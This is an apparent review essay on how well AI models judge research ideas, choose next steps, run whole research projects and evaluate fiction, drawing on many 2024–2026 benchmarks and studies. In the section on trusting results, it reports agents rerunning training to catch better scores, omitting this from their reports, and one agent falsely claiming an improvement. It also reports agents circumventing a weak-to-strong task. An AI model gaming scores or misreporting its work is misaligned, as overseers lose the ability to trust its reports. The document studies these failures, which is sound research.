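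Models can learn to ask good questions by copying an ideal questioner. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to copy both the questions of a program that calculates expected information gain and the program's running estimate of the answer. In one task, the player works out three hidden logic circuits by testing 18 of 24 possible inputs. Training raised the model's success rate on this task from zero to 93%. In a word-guessing game, the number of attempts the model needed fell from 32 to 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the program. The skill did not transfer to a game left out of training, so the model had learned these games rather than how to ask good questions in general.

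All of these games supply or imply the possibilities. *Re-Search* (2026) is closer to research because the hidden target is the idea behind a real paper. The model receives only the research problem, so it has to think of candidate ideas itself and test them by asking yes/no questions of a second model that has read the paper. The outcome depended largely on the early questions. In the logic puzzles of Huang and colleagues, however, a model that asked a bad first question usually did almost as well if its second was useful. A bad start seems to do more harm when the model has to think of the possibilities itself.

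Even *Re-Search* has a right answer, and expected information gain doesn't measure whether an answer is worth having. Tossing a coin yields one bit and testing a drug that has a 1% chance of curing a disease yields only 0.08 bits, but most people would rather know whether the drug works.

### Judging research proposals

The fullest test of research taste on work that nobody has done yet is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which measures how often models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and wrote questions that might have motivated it. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well in tests but let new attacks through in use. Opus 4.6 then wrote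 80 short proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection, mostly by the same model, cut them to three. This left 135 proposals for 45 questions.

Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three proposals alone, then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. One researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time before discussion, which is close to chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident. It was also higher when a researcher scored the two proposals further apart. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least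 two points apart. They also let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs.

That researcher's preference counted as the right answer for the pair. Scores from colleagues who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher matched it 77% of the time, which is the benchmark's estimate of human performance. The two editors discussed earlier also agreed 77% of the time, and here too even a perfect judge might score only about 87%.

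The recorded discussions show why initial agreement was low. In 17% of 129 disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two expected different experimental results, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. Discussion can correct a misreading, but differences over what matters most may be differences of taste in which neither researcher is wrong.

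Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from July 2026. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The two proposals in a pair could come from the same question or different ones, and the researchers tested models both with the question shown and with it hidden.

| Judge | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs), shown | Same question (18 pairs), shown | Same question, hidden |
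|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 77 | 76 | 82 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 69 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 66 | 33 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 60 | 67 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 52 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 51 | 31 | 31 |

The error bars are about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing and the ranking of the models means little. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored higher than Opus 5. Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at its lowest effort to 60% at its highest.

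Many scores on same-question pairs are well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means those models systematically chose the proposal that the researcher liked less. Their written reasons suggest that they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question. This was the main basis for the reasoning in 42% of same-question comparisons, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions, even though the scoring instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on it. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. Training a model to do what a user asks may teach it to prefer the most literal answer, whereas a good researcher often improves on the question.

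Models also failed to use some of their own relevant judgments when choosing between proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers matched the researchers' preferences fairly well (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51), but the models' overall choices had almost no relation to these novelty ratings. The models relied heavily on their ratings of importance, which were a poor guide to what researchers preferred.

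The gap between people and models is less certain than the scores of 77 and 60 suggest. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs, and without them the researchers score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the right answers, so a model could lose points for not sharing that person's outlook. Opus 4.6 had also repeatedly filtered the proposals, which probably removed the differences in quality that similar models detect most easily.

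TastyBench, a smaller benchmark from 2025, used citations to avoid relying on expert opinion. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning methods for language models, each with at least 20 citations, by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months. Judge models read a summary of each paper's core idea and chose between papers in pairs, and TastyBench compared the resulting ranking with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking poorly, and neither different prompts nor longer technical summaries helped. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking, but those sections often contain remarks that the researchers wrote after seeing their results.

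No person attempted the TastyBench task, so its results cannot show that models are worse than researchers. The task is also harder than the citation pairs that Scientific Judge did well on, because its 38 papers were all reasonably successful and on nearly the same subject.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts' preference for an idea is only a forecast of how the project will turn out. Two linked Stanford studies tested that forecast by having researchers carry out the ideas. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 specialists in language processing to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*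 (2026), reviewers gave its ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could have been chance. Si and colleagues also found that the system evaluated its own ideas poorly and that its ideas lacked variety.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from their preferred topics, without telling them its origin. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 specialists then reviewed the results, also without knowing the ideas' origins.

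| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On all four measures, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before the work was done and lower afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, but with only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, the final differences between the two groups could be chance. An idea's score beforehand only weakly predicted its score afterwards, and the AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to excite them less once the work was done.

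The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the study is poor evidence of how good AI ideas are in late 2026, but it is better evidence of how reviewers judge them. Experts reading a proposal overrated the machine's ideas but not their colleagues', perhaps because fluent writing hides weaknesses that an experiment exposes. AI judges make a related mistake. *HindSight* (2026) restricted an idea-generating system to literature from before a cutoff date and checked its ideas against papers published later. Language models judging the ideas overvalued those that sounded novel and undervalued those that anticipated real research. A model trained to match the first impressions of experts or of another model could learn the same error.

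### Conjectures in mathematics

A proof can settle whether a mathematical statement is true, but there is no such test of whether it was worth stating. *MECA* (2026), which presents an agent for constructing conjectures, reports that recent AI work in mathematics has largely aimed at solving or formalising targets supplied by people, benchmarks or existing texts. OpenAI's 2026 disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry fits this pattern because mathematicians had chosen the conjecture.

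Machine learning has helped people form conjectures for some years. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a workflow in which mathematicians who suspect that two kinds of object are related train a model to predict one from the other. If the model succeeds, they look at which features it relied on and use them to sharpen the conjecture. This led to a new relationship between algebraic and geometric properties of knots. The model found the pattern after people had chosen what to compare.

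Some newer systems take over more of the choice of which problems to pursue. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes HypothesiX, an agent that proposes conjectures. Its makers want a conjecture to reveal a concrete mathematical structure and to be important enough to start new research. Only 40 of its distinct conjectures, or 9.5%, survived a search for counterexamples. The researchers also scored the conjectures by their distance from known ones in a numerical representation. A dull conjecture can do well on both tests, because they measure only whether it is easily refuted and how closely it resembles known ones.

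*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) argues that AI systems will struggle to produce interesting results on their own unless they combine conjecturing, proving and forming concepts. In its system, the results of attempted proofs reshape both the conjectures and the data. The test was based on the history of Euler's conjecture about polyhedra. The system had to connect a number calculated from a shape's corners, edges and faces with other numbers that count its holes. It succeeded, although mathematicians already knew that this connection was valuable.

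No accepted test covers conjectures whose value is still unknown. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI on solved but unpublished problems, describes finding the right conjectures and definitions as at least as important as proving things, but says of measuring whether AI can do it that "we do not have concrete proposals". *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (July 2026) notes that most AI systems for mathematics aim to build objects, prove theorems or automate parts of research rather than find problems of high taste.

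### What makes an idea worth pursuing

Philosophers of science use the term "pursuitworthiness" for whether an idea is worth working on, which is a separate question from whether it is true. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi distinguishes machine learning that carries out a task from machine learning that helps set the research agenda. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, belongs to the first group because people had already decided that protein shapes were worth knowing. Systems that forecast discoveries or recommend projects help decide what to pursue, which researchers used to do themselves, and Khosrowi raises four questions about whether these systems can and should do this.

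He first asks whether such systems can guide discovery successfully, and how anyone would know. Success is hard to judge because a recommendation can change the outcome it predicts. If a funder backs the topics a system forecasts will flourish, those topics will attract researchers and citations, and the forecast will look correct even if other topics would have been a better use of the money.

He next asks whose standards the system applies. SciMuse, one of his examples, had 110 research group leaders rate how interesting 4,400 AI-generated ideas were, then trained models to predict the ratings. These models can only learn what interests people in that position. They don't measure whether an idea would benefit patients, or would appeal more to a newcomer than to a group leader.

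Khosrowi also doubts whether these systems can lead to real novelty. They learn from published research, which has been filtered by funding decisions, career strategy and journals' preferences. A system trained on this record can predict what scientists are likely to do, but useful advice may consist of promising ideas they are unlikely to try. One system he discusses, by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, addresses this by modelling which researchers have worked on which materials and with whom, so that it can look for plausible hypotheses that nobody is well placed to think of. Finally, he asks how a system should account for the social, moral and political values that shape the choice of research, a question that no record of past discoveries can settle.

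On this analysis, a machine would need to do more than match researchers' preferences to judge which problems are worth pursuing. It would need a standard of worth that differed from a forecast of what scientists will do, and its makers would need to compare projects that followed its advice with similar projects that did not.

### Proposing many ideas and picking the right one

A person who proposes ideas can be wrong most of the time, provided that someone else recognises the good ones. Proposing ideas and recognising good ones are separate abilities, even within a single model. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in safety-proposal TASTE, and 14% of the ratings that researchers gave them were 4 or 5, where 5 meant comparable to the work of a full-time safety researcher. It scored 45% when judging the same proposals. In SciMuse, group leaders gave nearly a quarter of the ideas one of the top two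 ratings, so finding the good ideas was harder than generating them.

Generating more ideas does not make up for a weak judge. Suppose one of eight ideas is clearly the best, and a judge runs a knockout tournament with the same chance of choosing correctly in every match. The best idea has to win three matches. A judge who is right 60% of the time will find it in 22% of tournaments, and one who is right 77% of the time will find it in 46%. With 64 ideas, it has to win six matches, and the chances fall to 5% and 21%. The best idea in a larger pool is probably better, but the judge is less likely to pick it.

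Human selection does not guarantee a good result either. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an AI system and entered the two they liked best in the selection round for the Fellows Program, without revealing that an AI had written them. Nobody noticed. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

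## Deciding what to do next in the middle of a project

After a researcher has chosen a problem and run a first experiment, most of the remaining work is a series of smaller decisions, each based on the latest result. Suppose she is testing a new way to train a model, and after a day the model's score is up by half a point. She has to decide whether to trust the gain or repeat the run to check it, and then whether to continue with the method, adjust it or switch to another.

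Errors accumulate over a project. If a project needs 20 decisions and a single wrong one ruins it, someone who is right 95% of the time will complete only 36% of projects. Mistakes in real projects do less damage, because people often notice them and go back. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If each longer task consisted of two shorter ones, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would complete only 21% of them. The actual rate is probably higher because the agents recover from some of their errors, although the longer tasks may also differ in kind.

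Decisions made in the middle of a project are hard to grade at the time, because good and bad choices can look equally sensible. Researchers therefore use finished projects. They show a model the record only up to a decision, ask it what to do next, and use the rest of the record to grade its answer. They can also give an agent a whole project and judge what it produces.

### Next steps at moments when people went wrong

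Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic Institute, June 2026) applies the hidden-outcome method to the company's own researchers. Between January and March 2026, they worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. The study picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour, a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better.

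The judge preferred the model's step 51% of the time when the model was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best in November 2025, and 64% of the time when it was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The 64% does not mean that the model chose as well as the researchers, because the study deliberately used moments when they had chosen badly. A footnote reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Ordinary work contains both kinds of moment. If detours make up a share *d* of a researcher's decisions and all the rest are strong moves, then:

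model's overall win rate = 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

If one in five of the researchers' decisions is a detour, the model wins 29% of the time. It wins half the time only if 68% of their decisions are detours. These estimates are rough because many decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20% figure is for the models in general rather than for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge simply favoured suggestions from other Claude models. If it did, it would have preferred them at the 127 strong moments too. However, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had information about where the researcher's choice had led but had to predict where the model's would have led. The study is more useful for comparing models with each other, because they all faced the same 129 moments. Anthropic calls the improvement "an early signal" and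 says people still have an advantage in knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

### Forks with a recorded outcome

It is easier to tell which option was better if agents have already tried both. For *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of agents working on software and machine learning research tasks, often with several attempts at each task. When one attempt succeeded and another failed, they found the fork where the two diverged. They also used single runs in which an agent chose a direction, failed and then succeeded by another route. Each test question shows a model the task, the work up to the fork and the two directions.

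Judge models first tried to answer each question from the wording of the two directions alone, and Pan and colleagues dropped any question that every judge got right. The judges then read the full record, and a question stayed only if they all agreed with the recorded answer. This left 502 of 4,657 candidate forks. Two people who reviewed a sample after seeing the outcomes agreed with the answer key in 170 of their 172 clear verdicts.

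Under the strict two-order rule described earlier, where guessing scores 25%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 14 models, with 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record, and 21.0% when only more work could show which direction was better. Moving two models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting changed their scores by only −0.2 and +2.2 points, and both already reasoned longest about the decisions they did worst on. If the evidence doesn't exist yet, a quick experiment will probably help more than further reasoning.

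This kind of judgement can improve with training. Pan and colleagues told a copy of a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, which direction was better and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained another copy, which was not told the answer, to reproduce that reasoning. On engineering tasks left out of training, the trained copy scored 47.9%, compared with 30.0% before training and 56.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

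The trained model then advised an agent on 41 unseen software tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Advice that was always right would have raised it to 39.0%. However, the advice covered decision points that Pan and colleagues had found in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the agent was told which decisions mattered and what the options were. A researcher in the middle of a new project has to work these out for herself.

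Agents do less well when they rank their own options. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models recent papers on language processing and had each propose and rank sets of five small follow-up experiments. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three judge models rated the results. The proposing model's top-ranked experiment matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but there was no clear evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first.

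### Four tests of whole projects

Choosing well at a fork is only part of running a project, and four studies have tested more of the process.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the AI safety problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to teach it. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A program scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak teacher and the same strong model trained on correct answers. People chose the problem, built the scoring and gave each agent a different starting direction, while the agents proposed and ran the experiments. The agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

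*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test described each experiment, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each of the eight AI research tasks had a score to raise and a limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

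*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training. The method had to beat a strong existing one. The standard for comparison was SDPO, a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

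Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra money for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

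| Study | Human yardstick | Agents' result |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Two researchers tuned known methods for seven days and closed 23% of the gap | Closed 97% of the gap |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Best expert attempt at each task | Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% range 1.15 to 4.37) |
| Owen and Bye | SDPO's gain over the existing method | GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the gain and Claude Fable 5 made no improvement |
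| Kirgis and colleagues | Standard of a leading conference | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

Sol's method would have reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up, but its method produced none.

### Trusting a result

Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because training is partly random. Suppose repeated runs typically vary by about one point. If an agent runs a useless method ten times and reports the best score, the method will appear to improve the score by about 1.5 points on average.

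When they struggled to make progress, both of Epoch AI's agents reran nearly identical training and kept the better results. Fable 5 wrote that the only point of its extra runs was to catch a better saved version of the model. Its final report barely touched on them, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye excluded these gains, but point out that a person would have to check everything such an agent reports.

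Even when they weren't fishing for good scores, the models were worse than experts at telling a real gain from luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people with the strongest results used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. It also packed several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom dropped an idea partway through.

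The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake of trusting negative results too readily. They tested reasonable hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when they found no effect. The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal could be useful. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded its work, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

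### Changing course

Both authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents' work became much weaker after those hypotheses failed. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The one studying tabular data considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that what it was looking for could not be found. Neither agent used even half of its budget for running the model.

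The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and its reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy that had no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely did.

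Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same problems, though this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The results warrant caution because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves in another way. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also no longer the strongest models.

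A later Epoch AI test is a clearer example of wrongly deciding to stop, because the abandoned method was known to work. Fable 5.1, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, started implementing SDPO but gave up after several negative results.

Making agents decide in advance what would count as failure may help. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It often wrote down the results it expected and the conditions under which it would cancel a run, and it searched the literature more widely. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the range was 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have been better. In the study of forks, by contrast, the models could not run experiments or look anything up during their extra reasoning.

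### What separated the successes from the failures

Agents did best when a program could score each attempt quickly and reliably, because they could then make up for poor choices by trying many ideas. If only one idea in fifty works and an agent can't tell which, trying 200 ideas gives it a 98% chance of finding at least one that works, and the score will show which it is. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the weak-teacher project, suggests that the volume of ideas may compensate for a lack of taste in this way. An accurate score also removes the problem seen earlier, where a larger pool of ideas made it harder for a weak judge to find the best one.

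Trying many ideas only helps if the ideas differ. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without assigned starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They closed almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had, while agents with assigned directions closed more than four times as much. Kanke saw similar convergence. For one of the papers, all eight runs of the four larger models listed the same experiment first. In the successful project, people supplied the problem, the score and much of the variety.

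An agent that relies on a score may learn only how to raise it. The best method from the weak-teacher project, developed on chat data, closed 94% of the gap on maths problems but only 47% on coding, though 47% was still twice the human figure. The second-best method worked on maths but made coding worse. One of the leading methods produced no significant gain when the team tried it on a full-size commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also found ways around the task. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, without using the teacher. The researchers disqualified these entries.

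Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much a visible score matters by altering four tasks. They told the model that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and removed the data it would normally use to check its progress. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, both drops could be chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts had worked with a visible score. But most researchers work in conditions closer to the altered tasks, since they usually have to invent their own measure of progress.

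The agents in Epoch AI's test also had clear figures to improve, but that was not enough. One reason is that the existing method was already strong, which left fewer easy gains. The human results used for comparison also differed. SDPO is a published success, and many attempts by other people probably led nowhere and went unpublished, so most researchers given Epoch AI's task would probably have fallen short of it. The 23% in the weak-teacher project came from two people spending a week on known methods, and a larger team with fresh ideas might have done much better.

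Epoch AI also asked for something new, and Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions and found no components that were new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, and 72% of them combined published parts, so combining known methods was enough to compete with experts on those tasks. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to speed up the training of a small model and also saw no fundamentally new method, though the models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results.

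Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a larger comparison, involving 936 studies by AI agents. People set the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. A new method, concept or problem setting appeared in 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies.

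## Judging fiction and prose

Research agents can make up for weak judgement by trying hundreds of ideas and scoring each one, but fiction has no comparable score. Stories are usually judged by which ones readers prefer, so any test of a machine's taste in fiction depends on which readers were asked. In published tests, models have picked the better of two pieces of writing about 50% to 80% of the time. Much of this variation comes from who wrote the pieces and who judged them.

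### Two benchmarks

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short stories in reply to a posted premise and readers vote for the ones they like. The test contains 2,480 pairs of stories posted since January 2023. In each pair, the story with more votes counts as the better one.

A story posted early has longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair of stories only if the more popular one had appeared later. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with nearly equal counts. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. These steps mattered, because small models trained on far larger sets of pairs levelled off at 65% accuracy without the timing rule and 70% without the length correction. The model trained without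 the length correction mostly picked the longer story.

The best untrained judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the Reddit vote 73% of the time. Several other large models scored about 70%, and the weakest small open models scored 58% to 60%. Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%, even though they were much smaller than Claude.

Models scored much lower on WritingPreferenceBench. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced this benchmark of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, covering fiction, poetry, speeches and product manuals. Twenty AI models wrote all of the texts. A filter removed those with serious errors of grammar or fact, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish. The benchmark kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better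 text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. Four reward models that only output a score averaged 52.7% accuracy, and fourteen untrained judge models averaged 53.9%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that ordinary reward models learn to detect errors but are poor at judging quality once the errors are gone. Individual models vary widely around the averages, however. The best untrained judge scored 68.7% on the English pairs. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, so the annotators' choices follow a pattern that a model can find. Two similar reasoning models scored only 62.5% and 56.8% in English.

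The 52.7% figure is also less reliable than it looks. One of the four models behind it was built to grade mathematics. That model and an unrelated one have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres in the results table, probably because of a copying error.

### Why the scores differ

Two judge models took both tests, and both did far worse on WritingPreferenceBench.

| Judge model | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | English fiction only |
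|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 49.3% | 40.8% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 70.0% | 56.6% | 55.5% |

Missing cues can explain only part of the drop. LitBench also balanced its pairs for length, and when Fein and colleagues read 50 of them, they found that stories rarely lost because of grammatical mistakes. The winners often had a twist or a good joke, while the losers tended to be dry or hard to follow.

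A bigger difference is that people wrote the LitBench stories and AI models wrote everything in WritingPreferenceBench. Amateur writers vary widely in ability, whereas two AI texts that have passed an error filter are both competent and often alike. A follow-up by Fein and colleagues supports this explanation. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and their best trained judge ranked each set. When 46 online workers compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories, they chose the highest-ranked 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at this, although it had scored 73% on stories by people.

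The answer keys also differ, since a Reddit total combines the votes of many readers, while a WritingPreferenceBench label can rest on two people out of three. LitBench's trained judges had also been trained on tens of thousands of earlier choices by the same community, while the reward models in the other test were not trained on its annotators' choices.

On English scripts, the models shared a preference that the annotators did not. Thirteen of the fourteen untrained judges scored below 50%, and three of them scored 17.4%. The percentages suggest there were only 23 pairs of scripts, so a few unusual pairs could have caused much of this disagreement.

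### Newer models and written reasons

The most recent scores on WritingPreferenceBench show little progress. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a sample of 263 pairs in both languages. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The best score, 63.9%, came from Qwen3-32B, an older open model, when it reasoned before answering. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so GPT-5.2 may have done no better than chance. Explicit criteria raised its score to 57.2% but did not help most of the other judges. These results date from June 2026, so they don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 do better.

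The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges do better when they write out their reasons. Reasoning helped Qwen3-32B slightly, and the best reward model on WritingPreferenceBench reasons before it chooses. But on LitBench, training a judge to write an explanation before choosing lowered its score from 78% to 72%.

One possible cause is that nobody checked the reasons. A judge choosing between two stories will often be right by luck, and training that rewards only the final choice then reinforces whatever poor reasoning came before it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this with 12,000 pairs for which people had written critiques. A second model learns from the critiques to list the points that a good comparison should cover, then marks each point as covered, missing or wrong. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus proportional to:

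quality = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that covers four points, misses two and gets one wrong scores 0.67. Getting a point wrong lowers the score more than leaving it out, and a wrong final choice earns no bonus. Judges trained this way beat judges trained only on the final choice across seven benchmarks, including LitBench. This suggests that giving reasons can help a judge of fiction if the training rewards good ones.

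### Favouring machine prose

WritingPreferenceBench compares AI texts with each other, but editors now receive both human and machine work. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. Both Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and a group of 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written them.

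People rated the AI and human stories about equally. The AI stories scored higher on authenticity (3.50 against 3.27) and elaboration (3.54 against 3.17), and the other nine differences could be due to chance. Llama rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities. On six of them, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every AI story a perfect 5, so those scores could not distinguish good AI stories from bad ones. Its ratings of the human stories also agreed little with people's, with correlations of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for how surprising a story was.

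The size of the bias is uncertain. Tutone and colleagues tested a single judge model, and each story had only about two human ratings, which would weaken any correlation. Also, 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the survey offered every story in Italian as well as English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some raters may have compared AI prose with human plots retold by an AI. That could have hidden a real preference for one set or the other.

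### Whether training changes a model's taste

AI judges might favour machine prose because the same training shapes how models write and how they judge. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes its writing more uniform, and might also teach it to reward uniform writing in others. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this in September 2026 on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of small open models whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Each copy wrote 20 stories for each of ten premises, then judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

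Training made the stories more predictable to a language model from a different family, based on the probability it gave each next word. By this measure, OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less.

The models' judgements barely shifted in the same direction. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the models which story was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point at every stage. The data were still consistent with a rise of about 5 points for pairs that differed greatly in predictability.

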